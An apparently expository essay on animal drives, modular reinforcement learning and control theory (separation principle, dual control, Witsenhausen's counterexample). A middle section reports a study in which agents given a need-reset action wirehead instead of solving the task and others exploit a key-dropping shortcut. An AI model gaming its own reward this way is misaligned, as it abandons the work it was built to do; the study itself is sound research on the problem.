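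The need for coordination explains why information about the body should reach many processes, while evolutionary history explains why peptides with other functions carry it. Function and mechanism are also separate in taste aversion. *Taste Processing* reports that vertebrates and some invertebrates learn to avoid unfamiliar tastes that precede illness, and *Another Example of Conditioned Taste Aversion* describes this learning in snails. Snails have no amygdala, so even among animals this learning does not require the circuit that Zimmerman studied.

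### An agent without a gut

A new lubricant might damage a warehouse robot's bearings over three weeks. To learn from this, the robot needs a sensor that detects the damage, a record that goes back far enough to include the lubricant, and some idea of what can wear out a bearing. Lubricants, heavy loads and dust are plausible causes, while the colour of the parcels is not. The designer can supply these assumptions, or the robot can learn them from the records of other machines. The robot has no use for an inborn suspicion of new foods, because it cannot get food poisoning.

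The robot could also work without anything like nausea. Nausea teaches an animal what to avoid, and it also stops the animal eating while the poison may still be in its stomach. A robot with a damaged bearing may also have to stop, but its controller can send the order to stop separately from the signal that corrects its lubricant records.

Some conditions will still affect the whole robot. If it overheats, its motors, charger and processor should all respond to the same temperature reading, which would act like a hormone. The designer could also choose exactly which parts respond, slowing the motors and postponing heavy computation without affecting the camera or the robot's memory of the warehouse.

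## Many drives competing for one body

A robot that is overheating and almost out of charge has to choose between stopping to cool down and driving to a socket. Its designer could settle this with one reward function that scores temperature, charge and parcels delivered on a single scale. Animals face such conflicts all the time, but their brains don't seem to work from a single formula. They have separate circuits for hunger, thirst, itch, nausea, fear and other drives, and these circuits influence each other by many routes.

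### Cell types as a list of rules

Chen and Macosko use recent atlases of the mouse brain to try to explain this variety. Researchers made the atlases by measuring which genes were active in millions of individual cells and grouping similar cells into types. The atlases show the greatest variety in the hypothalamus, the brainstem and other deep regions, although one earlier estimate had given the cortex as many as 1,000 types. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but like the striatum and hippocampus, they mostly repeat a much smaller set of types.

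Chen and Macosko compare the regions using a power law,

$$T = cN^k$$

where $T$ is the number of cell types in a region, $N$ is its number of neurons, and $c$ and $k$ are constants. If $k$ is 0.2, a region with ten times as many neurons has only 1.6 times as many types. If $k$ is 1.2, it has 16 times as many. Those two values are only illustrations, but Chen and Macosko conclude that $k$ is below 1 in Byrnes's learning subsystem and above 1 in his steering subsystem.

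Their explanation is that the learning subsystem runs general-purpose algorithms. The same circuitry can learn about faces or music, so evolution can enlarge it by adding copies, much as an engineer adds units to a network without rewriting the code. They compare the steering subsystem to "business logic", the part of a company's software that handles tax rules and other special cases. To make an animal swallow, for example, the brainstem has to activate dozens of muscles in the right order and with the right timing to keep food out of the airway. That sequence doesn't follow from any general principle and can't be reused for other actions, such as scratching an itch.

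They think the animal's reward function is also a long list of this kind. A chess program can manage with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but an animal can fail in many ways and cannot start again. Some experiments support this view. Researchers have produced thirst, itch and nausea in rodents by stimulating particular groups of cells, and stimulation deep in the brain has caused despair, shame and extreme generosity in human patients.

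The cell counts are weaker evidence because they could partly reflect accumulated evolutionary history. The yeast pump's ring gained a third kind of protein without gaining a new ability, and cell types might multiply the same way. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, note that natural selection alone does not seem to explain the rising complexity of living things, and that random drift and relaxed selection probably contributed. An atlas that sorts cells by gene activity does not show whether two types do different jobs.

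Drift alone might still explain why the cortex has fewer cell types than the steering subsystem. A mutation that alters a cell type in the cortex affects millions of copies at once, so it is more likely to do harm and be removed by selection. A change to a small cluster in the brainstem might do too little harm to be removed. Silencing the types one at a time would be a better test than comparing the two regions. If each type carries out its own rule, silencing it should abolish one reaction and leave the others intact. Researchers have done this for only a small part of the steering subsystem.

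Even if all the rules are useful, the cell types may exist only because a genome has to specify those rules. Genes work through general instructions, so a cell that needs its own connections has to differ chemically from its neighbours. A programmer can add a rule with another line of code, so an artificial agent with many ways to fail may need a long list of rules, but it doesn't need a new kind of part for each one.

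Chen and Macosko also don't provide independent support for Byrnes's division of the brain, since they credit him with inspiring the idea and helping with the writing. But several research groups made the atlases, and their results agree on where the variety is.

### When hunger meets pain, fear and thirst

Hunger affects more than eating. According to the review *Understanding how discrete populations of hypothalamic neurons orchestrate complicated behavioral states*, hungry animals grow and reproduce less, feel less pain, explore more and release more stress hormones. A small population of cells in the hypothalamus, the AgRP neurons, helps coordinate these changes.

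Hunger's effect on pain depends on whether the pain is brief or lasting. The Transmitter's *Should I stay (and eat) or should I go?* describes experiments from Nicholas Betley's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, in which hungry mice licked an inflamed paw less than other mice did but reacted as usual to brief heat or pressure. Brief pain also suppressed their appetite. These priorities make sense, because a burn needs attention at once, while an animal with an injury that takes months to heal still has to leave its nest to eat. Activating about 300 hunger neurons with fibres to the parabrachial nucleus, the hindbrain structure that also relays illness signals, almost completely stopped the lasting pain.

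Thirst and fear also reduce lasting pain, according to Penn Today, the university's news site. The circuits for these more urgent needs release a messenger called neuropeptide Y, which quiets certain cells in the parabrachial nucleus. Betley's team expected those cells to form a distinct type, but found them scattered across many types. The same rule can evidently act on many types of cell through one receptor, so the number of cell types is a poor guide to the number of rules.

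A simple ranking of needs doesn't explain everything about pain. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *The analgesic effect of refeeding on acute and chronic inflammatory pain*, found that 24 hours of fasting reduced inflammatory pain in animals, and that the pain remained lower after they had eaten for two hours. It was also lower after they ate agar, a jelly without calories. If hunger suppressed pain only to free the animal to look for food, the pain should have returned after the meal.

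Pain and fear can also suppress feeding, apparently through several pathways. Phua, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception*, found parabrachial cells that respond to pain and make mice eat less often and work less for food. These cells are different from the ones that signal danger to the amygdala. *Parabrachial-to-parasubthalamic nucleus pathway mediates fear-induced suppression of feeding in male mice* traces the effect of fear to another pathway. *Distinct CaMKII neurons in anterior cingulate cortex regulate anxiety-like behavior* links the loss of appetite during inflammatory pain to cells that send fibres from the cortex to the nucleus accumbens.

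Nobody has found a single place where hunger overrides fear. In unpublished work that The Transmitter describes, mice that smelled a predator put food first only when Betley's team activated many of their hunger neurons, and the number needed varied between mice. Another group found that hunger neurons strengthen hunger signals and weaken anxiety signals in one brain region that helps regulate emotion.

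An engineer building a robot would have little reason to copy this web of connections. Ten drives form 45 pairs, and each pair could need two rules, one for each direction of influence. With a common scale, each drive needs only one score. If a burn scores 9, hunger 6 and an old injury 3, the robot deals with the burn first, then looks for food, then rests the injury, which is the order that Betley's mice followed. The scores can change with circumstances, so the robot can make exceptions. It can also ignore a damaged wheel for an hour without weakening the signal from it, because its controller can give that signal less weight.

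Choosing the more urgent need at every moment can waste time, though. Suppose food and water are a minute's walk apart and an animal needs 16 helpings of each. It may walk for 31 minutes if it always goes to whichever it needs slightly more, but only one minute if it finishes one before starting the other.

Mice seem to have a built-in tendency to stick with a choice. *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* gave hungry and thirsty mice hundreds of choices between water and salty liquid food from two equally close spouts, so switching took no extra effort. The researchers called this Buridan's assay, after the imaginary donkey that starves because it cannot choose between two equally good options. The mice chose the same thing many times in a row, about 16 on average according to the fitted pattern, and then suddenly switched. A mouse's last choice predicted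 its next one better than its relative hunger and thirst did.

About a fifth of the neurons that the researchers recorded carried information about the next choice before the mouse knew a reward was available. Their model represents the brain's state as a particle in a landscape with one valley for food and another for water. Hunger and thirst change the shape of the valleys, and random activity occasionally knocks the particle from one to the other. When the researchers stimulated thirst neurons for ten seconds, hungry mice sometimes switched to water and kept choosing it for at least ten seconds after the stimulation ended.

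This arrangement doesn't always produce a balance. Live Science's *Feel Controlled by Your Hunger?* describes an earlier experiment in which mice that were both hungry and thirsty went for the food, while thirsty mice that had eaten drank. The outcome may depend on how strong each need is and how many choices the animal gets. An agent with several needs and one body has to avoid switching too often, but a robot could do this without randomness by staying with its current task until another need became more urgent by a fixed margin.

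### A separate learner for each need

Separate drives might also make learning easier. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, using a small grid world with a different resource in each corner. An agent could see only the squares next to it and its four internal levels, one for each resource. Each level rose when the agent reached a square with the matching resource and fell by 0.004 at every step. All four started at 0.5 and had a set point of 5. The agent had a single life of 30,000 steps, so it had to learn while its levels were falling.

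The researchers compared two designs. In the first, one neural network estimated the value of moving in each direction, and its reward came from the homeostatic formula applied to all four needs together. The second had four smaller networks that saw the same things, but each received reward only for its own need. Both designs had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. At each step, the second agent added up the four estimates for each direction and chose the direction with the highest total:

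$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{4} Q_i(a)$$

Here $Q_i(a)$ is the value that network $i$ gives to action $a$. If the food network gives 3 to moving left and 1 to moving right, and the water network gives them 1 and 2, then left has the higher total, 4 to 3.

Learners like these usually start by moving at random, because an agent that always takes the best-looking action may never discover a better one. Dulberg and colleagues reduced the share of random moves from 100 per cent to 1 per cent over periods ranging from 1 step to 10,000. The single learner did better with a longer period. The four learners did at least as well as the best single learners, even when the period lasted only one step.

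The researchers think that the needs themselves made the agent explore. When food runs low, the food network's estimates have more influence on the total, so the agent heads for food. The other three networks learn from everything the agent comes across on the way, so the trip also serves as exploration for them. The water network, for example, learns about squares that the agent would have had no reason to visit for water.

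Halfway through each agent's life, the researchers fixed one of its levels at 20, far above anything it had experienced. The four-network agent still kept its other needs near their set points. The single learner became much worse at controlling its other needs and did not clearly recover.

The reward formula may be partly to blame for this. The single learner's drive was the square root of the sum of the four deviations, each raised to the fourth power. If the other needs are all at their set points, bringing one level from 2 units away to 1 unit away reduces the drive from 4 to 1, so the reward is 3. With another level stuck 15 units too high, the same improvement is worth only

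$$\sqrt{15^4 + 2^4} - \sqrt{15^4 + 1^4} \approx 0.03$$

The single learner had therefore lost almost all its incentive to look after the remaining needs, while each separate learner could still earn 3. A single learner whose reward was the plain sum of four separate drives would not have had this problem, but the experiment didn't include one. Both agents also had little reason to plan a trip across the grid, because the discount reduced a reward ten steps away to about a thousandth of its value.

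A larger study by the same team, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), tested more needs and a variety of environments, including some that changed over time. The separate learners coped better with changing environments and kept their advantage as the number of needs grew. The team attributed this advantage to the learners' built-in exploration and more efficient representations, and suggests that the same principles may explain why people have long described themselves as having "multiple selves".

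These results come from simple simulated worlds, and they support separating drives rather than blending them. They fit the design of Millidge and colleagues, which keeps a separate value for each type of reward and combines the values only when the agent has to choose. They do not support routes by which hunger alters pain, growth or memory.

Adding up separate values can also go wrong. Imagine an agent standing with food one step to its left and water one step to its right. Each is worth 1, and the discount is 0.9. A third network represents fatigue and subtracts 0.02 for a move. Each network assumes that all later moves will suit its own need. The food and water networks therefore each give staying put a value of 0.9, because each expects to reach its goal on the following step. The totals are

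$$\text{stay: } 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.80 \qquad \text{left: } 1 + 0.81 - 0.02 = 1.79$$

Going right has the same total as going left, so the agent stays where it is. The calculation is the same at every later step, so the agent starves, like Buridan's donkey. A single learner would calculate that staying forever is worth 0 and fetching both is worth about 1.76. A little random movement would break the deadlock, and the random switching in mice may do something similar. An engineer could also prevent the deadlock by training each network on the moves the whole agent actually makes.

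### Can one number represent every need?

Another reason to keep drives separate, according to Hamidi and Deacon, is that some needs are limits to stay within rather than quantities to maximise. Suppose foraging in the open brings an animal 10 units of food a day with a 4 per cent risk of death, while staying in the nest brings no food and no risk. To get as much food as it can while keeping its average risk at or below 2 per cent, the animal should forage on half of all days.

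A fixed reward cannot express this goal. If the reward is the food minus $w$ times the percentage risk, a day of foraging is worth $10 - 4w$. The animal should then forage every day if $w$ is less than 2.5 and never if $w$ is greater than 2.5. When $w$ is exactly 2.5, every mixture of foraging and not foraging is equally good, so the animal has no reason to prefer foraging half the time.

Hamidi and Deacon connect this to a theorem by Bowling and colleagues, which lists the conditions that preferences must meet before a single reward can represent them. One condition is that mixing two options equally with a third must not reverse the preference between them. Suppose a patch near the nest offers 3 units of food at a 2 per cent risk. The animal should prefer this patch to daily foraging in the open, where the risk exceeds its limit. But if it spends half its days in the nest, the open field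 gives 5 units at an average risk of 2 per cent, and the nearby patch gives 1.5 units at 1 per cent. The animal should now prefer the open field, which reverses its original preference.

Having many drives is not enough to make this argument work, as Hamidi and Deacon acknowledge. A fixed drive function like the one Keramati and Gutkin use combines any number of needs into a single value, and the agent can treat changing priorities as part of its situation. The same reply can answer much of the foraging example. If the animal keeps track of the risk it has recently taken, a single reward with a large penalty for exceeding the limit would lead it to forage every other day.

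It is also unclear whether animals have limits on their average risk. Food is worth more to a starving animal than to a well-fed one. A drive that rises steeply near starvation can represent this in a single number. An animal with such a drive would forage when its reserves were low and rest when they were high.

Hamidi and Deacon also cite Dulberg's agents, along with evidence that individual dopamine neurons respond to different features of a situation. This suggests that separate signals can be useful, but it doesn't show that a single number can't represent the goal. An agent may learn a goal more easily in parts even when one formula defines it correctly.

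### Satisfied without doing the task

Some AI safety writers hope that agents whose drives can be satisfied would be safer than agents that maximise something without limit. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* contrasts living things, which keep temperature, food and company within a good-enough range, with an imaginary machine that sacrifices everything to make more paperclips. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* adds that the brain adjusts the importance of different goals as the body's needs change.

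*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tests whether limiting a reward protects it from exploitation. In the main task, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal earned a reward of up to 1, with faster solutions earning more. The agent also had three needs, which it could relieve by seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time. The agent's drive was the sum of the squared needs, and any reduction in drive counted as reward.

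Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs to zero. Using it in place of the task is a form of wireheading, which means manipulating one's own reward signal instead of doing what the reward is meant to encourage. The action could not earn much. Increases in drive cancel out later reductions, so the total relief in an episode cannot exceed the starting drive:

$$3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$$

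An agent that never reached the goal could therefore earn at most 0.75, however often it reset its needs. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found that, in every layout, an agent with the reset action could earn at least 1.46 by reaching the goal. The best strategy found was to reset once or twice and also solve the task.

The agents failed to learn this strategy. With the reset action, only 2 of 80 learned to solve the main task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task with a locked door, none of 20 succeeded with the reset action, and all 20 succeeded without it. When Metoyer replayed the failed agents from the main task, they collected 93 to 96 per cent of the maximum discounted relief, but less than half of what they could have earned by solving the task.

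Their behaviour was close to random, and some used the reset less often than chance, so they had not become obsessed with it either. Metoyer suggests that a random agent would reset its needs about 91 times in 640 steps and so collect nearly all the available relief without learning anything. The frequent small rewards from relief might then drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. Metoyer did not test this explanation. The experiments used essentially one configuration of one learning method, so a learner that explored differently might succeed.

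A small penalty for each reset solved the problem. In one version of the main task, 1 agent in 20 succeeded with no penalty, 3 succeeded with a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 succeeded with a penalty of 0.1. Without the reset action, all 20 agents with needs learned the task, compared with 11 of 20 that received only the reward for reaching the goal. But agents whose needs never grew back learned about as quickly, so the benefit probably came from the one-time rewards for finding the key and opening the door.

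Metoyer's agents did nothing extreme, so the results don't contradict the hope that bounded drives discourage extreme behaviour. But they do show that a limit on reward doesn't guarantee that an agent will do its job. Idleness would be a nuisance in a parcel robot, but it could be dangerous in a machine that monitors a patient's breathing.

Having several drives might in principle protect an agent from such shortcuts. Chen and Macosko describe the brain's opposing drives as a system of checks and balances, and suggest that AI models may be hard to align with human aims partly because they lack such a system. In Metoyer's experiment, the reset relieved all three needs at once, so having several needs gave no protection.

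Other agents, which had no reset action, found a shortcut for a single need by dropping the key and picking it up again. This left the other two needs to grow. If two needs rise from 0.5 to their maximum of 1 while the agent relieves the third completely, its total reward from the needs is

$$0.25 - 2 \times (1 - 0.25) = -1.25$$

This shortcut should have been a bad strategy because it neglected the agents' other needs, but the agents still had to learn that it was. In the second task, almost every agent had given it up by the end of training. In the main task, 18 of 20 agents adopted it when their needs grew quickly, and none did when their needs grew slowly.

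## When learning about the world can be separated from wanting

Several of the designs described so far keep a record of the world that the agent's needs don't alter, and use those needs only to choose actions. A theorem in control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems, gives conditions under which this separation doesn't worsen performance. The cases where those conditions don't hold show what kinds of mixing a learner with drives might need.

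### The separation principle

The theorem, called the separation principle, covers an agent that has only noisy measurements of the state. It applies when three conditions hold. The dynamics are linear, so the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the action, plus noise. The penalties are quadratic, so an error twice as large carries four times the penalty. The noise is Gaussian, so it follows a bell curve.

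Under these conditions, the best controller has two parts. An estimator (the Kalman filter) combines the measurements into a best estimate of the state, and a regulator acts on that estimate as if it were the true state. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, shows that the estimator's formula does not include the costs and the regulator's formula does not include the amounts of noise.

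Suppose a boat has to stay beside a buoy. Its distance from the buoy is $x$, its engine moves it by $u$ each minute, and the waves move it by a random amount $w$. Its sensor gives a reading $y$ with a random error $v$:

$$x' = x + u + w, \qquad y = x + v$$

Both $w$ and $v$ have a variance of 1. Each minute costs $x^2 + Ru^2$, where $R$ is the price of effort.

To find the best regulator, write the future cost of being at distance $x$ as $Px^2$, leaving out the part due to noise, which the engine cannot change. A push of $u$ costs $Ru^2$ now and $P(x+u)^2$ later. The total is smallest when

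$$u = -Kx, \qquad K = \frac{P}{R+P}$$

Putting this push back into the cost gives

$$P = 1 + \frac{RP}{R+P}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad P^2 = P + R$$

If $R$ is 1, then $P$ is 1.618 and the control gain $K$ is 1.618/2.618 = 0.618, so the boat should correct about 62 per cent of its estimated distance each minute. If $R$ is 6, then $P$ is 3 and $K$ is 3/9 = 0.333, so the boat should correct only a third.

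The estimator needs its own gain, which determines how far each reading should change the estimate. Let $\Sigma$ be the variance of the boat's prediction just before a reading. The best correction is a fraction $L$ of the difference between the reading and the prediction:

$$L = \frac{\Sigma}{\Sigma + 1}$$

The 1 is the variance of the sensor's error. The correction leaves a variance of $\Sigma/(\Sigma+1)$, and the waves add 1 before the next reading. Once the variance has settled,

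$$\Sigma = \frac{\Sigma}{\Sigma+1} + 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Sigma^2 = \Sigma + 1$$

This makes $\Sigma$ 1.618 and the estimation gain $L$ 0.618, the same as the control gain $K$ when the effort penalty $R$ is 1. This calculation doesn't use $R$, so raising $R$ from 1 to 6 lowers $K$ to 0.333 but leaves $L$ at 0.618. If the variance of the sensor's error rises to 6 instead, $L$ falls to 0.333 and $K$ does not change.

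If an animal met these conditions, hunger would change how good or bad different outcomes are for it. This should alter what the animal does, but not how it estimates the state of its surroundings.

The division works because the boat adds the same push $u$ to its predicted position as the engine adds to its actual position, so $u$ cancels out of the error. The expected value of $x^2$ is the square of the estimate plus the variance, and pushing can reduce only the square. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* points out that early proofs often assumed, without checking, that the error does not depend on the control. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016) describes a related result for control over a noisy channel. Acting on the best estimate as if it were true is optimal if and only if present actions cannot affect future uncertainty.

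Even in this ideal case, the regulator needs the estimate, and the estimator needs a copy of every command so that it doesn't attribute motion caused by those commands to waves. *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (2019) applies the principle to models of the mind, treating perception as the estimator and action as the regulator. It also offers an alternative that does not divide the two. The theorem shows that a divided agent can do as well as any other under these conditions, but it does not rule out an undivided one.

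### Actions that reveal information

In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described a situation in which the division fails. He called it dual control, because an action can both serve the agent's present aim and teach it something. Suppose a bird knows a bush that always yields 0.5 units of food per visit. It has also found an unfamiliar bush that, with a probability of 40 per cent, yields 1 unit on every visit, and otherwise always yields nothing. The unfamiliar bush is worth 0.4 on average, so a bird with time for only one visit should go to the familiar one. If the bird has $N$ visits and tries the unfamiliar bush first, it can expect

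$$0.4N + 0.6 \times 0.5(N-1)$$

Trying the unfamiliar bush first yields an average total of 1.1 over two visits, compared with 1 for staying with the familiar bush. Over ten visits it yields 6.7, compared with 5. But a bird that treats its best estimate as the truth will compare 0.4 for the unfamiliar bush with 0.5 for the familiar one every time, choose the familiar one, and never find out if that estimate is wrong.

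An agent can plan better by considering its uncertainty about the world as well as its estimate. *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson, 2026) treats both as part of the agent's state, which changes with each new observation. Because actions affect what the agent will know later, the one with the lowest immediate cost may be the wrong choice. The rule for updating beliefs after an observation still does not depend on the costs.

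Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations*, studied systems in which the action changes the strength of the sensor's signal. The standard controller can then happen to choose exactly the push at which the sensor registers nothing. Take a two-step task with all costs set to 1, an initial variance of 4 and a sensor variance of 1. Apart from a constant, the expected cost is

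$$2.5\,d^2 + \frac{0.5}{0.25 + d^2}$$

where $d$ is the difference between the push and the standard controller's choice. The $2.5\,d^2$ is the ordinary cost of pushing differently, and the fraction is the cost of the uncertainty that remains. The standard choice, $d = 0$, costs 2.00, whereas pushing 0.44 more or less costs about 1.61. The standard controller has found the worst push in its neighbourhood. Its estimator is not at fault, since the Kalman filter still gives the best possible estimate in these systems. The regulator needs to know the variance too.

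### Curiosity as a starting drive

Feldbaum showed that an agent could in principle calculate the best balance between acting and learning, but the calculation is usually too large to carry out. A simpler approach is to reward information for its own sake. Suppose the bird adds a bonus of $0.2/(n+1)$ to the score of a bush it has visited $n$ times. The unfamiliar bush now scores 0.6, so the bird tries it. If the bush is empty, its score falls to 0.1 and the bird goes back to the familiar one, whose bonus has almost vanished. The bonus produces the right behaviour here without any planning. But it would also lead the bird to try the unfamiliar bush on the last visit of its life, when the information is useless.

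Monkeys also seek information they cannot use. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, let thirsty monkeys choose between two targets. One led to a symbol that revealed whether the next drink would be large or small, and the other to a symbol that revealed nothing. The choice did not affect the size of the drink. The monkeys strongly preferred the informative target, and dopamine neurons that responded to the prospect of water also responded to the prospect of information. This looks more like a reward for information itself than a calculation of its usefulness, although the monkeys may have learned elsewhere that information is usually worth having.

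Byrnes thinks a learner needs an inborn curiosity drive only until experience teaches it that seeking information is useful. To show that the drive matters, he cites the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in *Two subsystems*. Rewards in the game are rare, and learning programs mastered it only after researchers gave them something like curiosity.

Rantzer's *Minimax optimal dual control* (April 2026) shows the same pattern over time. It derives the best controller for a linear system when the effects of the controller's own actions are unknown. An agent can learn how such a system moves on its own by watching it, but it has to act to find out what its actions do. While data are scarce, the best controller adds random pushes. Once it has enough data, it stops adding them and acts on its best estimate as if it were true, in line with the separation principle.

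This supports Byrnes's view that a learner needs extra exploration mainly at the start. It gives less support to his view that the exploration must come from a drive, because Rantzer's controller gets no reward for information. Dulberg's agents had no curiosity drive either, and explored because their needs conflicted.

Random actions work poorly in a long task, however. If reaching a reward takes 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, random choices will succeed about once in a million ($2^{20}$) attempts. A bonus for reaching unfamiliar places can lead the agent a little further each time, so it may need only dozens of attempts. In a difficult world, a learner that starts from nothing therefore needs a better source of informative experience than chance. An inborn curiosity drive is one such source, but demonstrations by a teacher or records of other agents' experience could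 largely replace it.

Byrnes's claim that learned curiosity can later take over is plausible if the learner has had enough practice to judge when information is worth seeking. Keeping the inborn drive would then keep making the learner slightly worse off. For example, on its last visit, the curious bird gives up 0.5 units of food for an average of 0.4.

### Rewards for agents with limits

Curiosity is an example of a more general finding by Singh, Lewis and Barto. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) shows that the best reward to give an agent can differ from the designer's own goal. In one simulation, an agent lived in a small grid with food in one place and water in another, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. The designer's score depended only on how much of its life the agent spent not hungry. The researchers let agents learn with many different reward functions and compared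 their scores. The best reward functions also rewarded the agent for not being thirsty, although thirst did not count toward the score.

The extra reward helps because the agent has limits. Suppose an agent needs three steps to reach the water and drink, and then four more to reach the food and eat. If it can plan only four steps ahead, it cannot foresee a meal from where it starts, so the designer's goal gives it no reason to drink. With a small reward for drinking, it goes to the water, and from there it can plan the four steps to the meal. An agent that could plan seven steps ahead would drink without the extra reward.

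Thirst therefore makes up for an animal's lack of foresight. Much of animal motivation may work this way, since natural selection favours reproduction but animals mostly pursue food, safety, mates and novelty. If an agent could learn and plan without limit, no other reward would produce a better score than the designer's goal. The right additional drives depend on what a learner cannot do, so an engineer may have to change them as the learner improves. She also has to test them, because agents in Metoyer's experiments almost never learned the task when they could easily relieve their needs.

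### When parts of an agent know different things

The separation principle also assumes that a single controller remembers everything it has measured. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen gave an example in which two controllers hold different information. A quantity starts at a random value with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. An early controller measures it exactly and may change it, with a penalty of 0.04 times the square of the change. A late controller receives a reading with a noise variance of 1 and tries to cancel the quantity. Its action carries no penalty, but there is a penalty equal to the square of whatever remains. The two controllers cannot communicate.

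The problem has linear dynamics, a quadratic loss and Gaussian noise, so one might expect the best strategy to be linear too, with each controller acting in proportion to its measurement. The best linear strategy has a loss of 0.96. Under that strategy, the early controller does almost nothing and the late controller relies on its noisy measurement.

Witsenhausen found something better. The early controller can move every positive value to +5 and every negative value to −5. The formula for this strategy, as *Low-Power Optimal Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample* (2025) writes it, is

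$$U_1 = a \cdot \text{sign}(X_0) - X_0$$

where $X_0$ is the starting value, $U_1$ is the change, and here $a = 5$. The starting value is on average $5\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 3.99$ away from zero, so the average cost is

$$0.04 \times (25 - 2 \times 5 \times 3.99 + 25) \approx 0.404$$

The late controller now only has to distinguish +5 from −5, which are so far apart that it almost never makes a mistake. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) describes later computer searches that found even better strategies, and proves exactly when the linear strategy is best. By the paper's formula, for a standard deviation of 5, the early controller's cost factor would have to be at least 3.9 for the linear strategy to be best, and here it is 0.04.

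The early controller accepts a penalty for changing the quantity so that the late controller can read it more easily. If the early controller could send the exact starting value instead, it could leave the quantity alone, the late controller could cancel the quantity completely, and the total penalty would be zero.

Brains have a similar difficulty, because nerve cells are noisy and no region receives everything that the others register. A sensory region can strengthen an important signal so that other regions detect it more easily, though this takes energy. This is only loosely parallel to Witsenhausen's problem, but it is a reason for perception to depend on what matters to the animal.

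Motivation can also usefully affect perception when a learner can't observe everything at once. Suppose the boat's sensor could measure either of two quantities each minute, but not both. A reading reduces the variance of either estimate from 1.618 to 0.618. If errors in one quantity matter nine times as much as errors in the other, measuring that quantity is nine times as valuable. The relative importance of the errors now affects estimation, but only by determining which quantity the sensor measures. A hungry animal that can look in only one direction at a time has the same reason to look towards likely food.

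Human attention follows reward, but not always usefully. In *Value-driven attentional capture* (2011), Anderson, Laurent and Yantis paid people for finding circles of particular colours. Later, the same people had to find an object by its shape, with no money at stake and colour irrelevant. Objects in a previously rewarded colour still distracted them and slowed their responses. An agent that chose where to look by what was currently useful would have stopped favouring the colour as soon as the payments ended. Any agent that can't look everywhere benefits from guiding its attention by value, but an engineer could leave out a bias that outlasts the reward.

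### When the world is too large to model

An agent may also have too little memory or computing power to model its whole world. It then has to decide what to leave out. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a limited agent should keep whatever it needs for predicting value. For a way of behaving $\pi$ and an estimate $v$ of how good each situation is, a model predicts

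$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

A model can be used to calculate the average reward $r$ for the next step from situation $s$, plus the discounted value of the situation $s'$ that follows. Two models are value equivalent for a set of behaviours and a set of value functions if they produce the same result for every combination of behaviour and value function. Their predictions may otherwise differ.

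Suppose a path leads to a meadow half the time and to a stream the other half. A hungry animal can find equally good food at both, so each is worth 4. A model in which the path always leads to the stream is wrong, but it gives the path the correct value of 4. If the animal becomes thirsty, the stream may be worth 8 and the meadow 0. The path is still worth 4 on average, but the faulty model now predicts 8.

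A model that is good enough for one need can fail for another. Grimm and colleagues proved that the set of adequate models shrinks as the agent has to handle more behaviours and value functions, until only the true model is left. For example, in a small world with 10 situations and 2 actions, a model consists of 20 lists of 10 probabilities. Each list adds up to 1, so it has nine free numbers, which makes 180 in total. If the agent has to evaluate both actions in every situation, each unrelated value function fixes one number in every list. One value function leaves 160 numbers free, three leave 120, and nine leave none.

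Having many drives therefore makes it harder to justify a world model shaped by what the animal wants at the moment. An animal that may be hungry, thirsty, cold or frightened tomorrow needs a model that works in all those states, so the model has to be close to the truth. Even an agent with one need may have to handle several value functions, because the value of a situation depends on what the agent plans to do next.

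When memory is very limited, though, accuracy alone is a poor guide to what to store. Suppose an agent can learn only one rule. One rule predicts which of eight colours a lamp will show, and the other predicts whether a feeder will be full, which happens on half of all days. The lamp rule removes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of uncertainty a day and the feeder rule removes 1, so an agent that wants the most accurate predictions will learn the lamp rule. If a full feeder is worth 1 and walking there subtracts 0.5, that agent can at best break even. An agent that learns the feeder rule walks there only when the feeder is full, and gains 0.25 a day on average. Grimm and colleagues proved more generally that the model that fits the data best can be inadequate even when another model of the same kind would be adequate.

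Later work considers agents too limited to learn even a value-equivalent model. *Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam, 2022) analyses the trade-off between making a model simple enough to learn and losing reward as a result. The designer can either set the acceptable loss and look for the simplest model that meets it, or set the agent's capacity and look for the best model that fits. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) treats learning as a form of compression, in which the agent devotes its capacity to the parts of the world that its planning depends on.

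Human memory also favours events connected with reward. Wittmann, Schott and colleagues (2005) showed people pictures, some of which signalled a chance to win money in a simple task that followed. Three weeks later, people remembered those pictures better than the others. The study, *Reward-related fMRI activation of dopaminergic midbrain is associated with enhanced hippocampus-dependent long-term memory formation*, also linked remembering these pictures to stronger activity in the hippocampus and midbrain. Favouring rewarded events makes sense if past reward is a sign of future usefulness, but the sign is imperfect and animals do not rely on it entirely. Costa's rats, for example, learned which neutral cue followed which before either had any connection with food.

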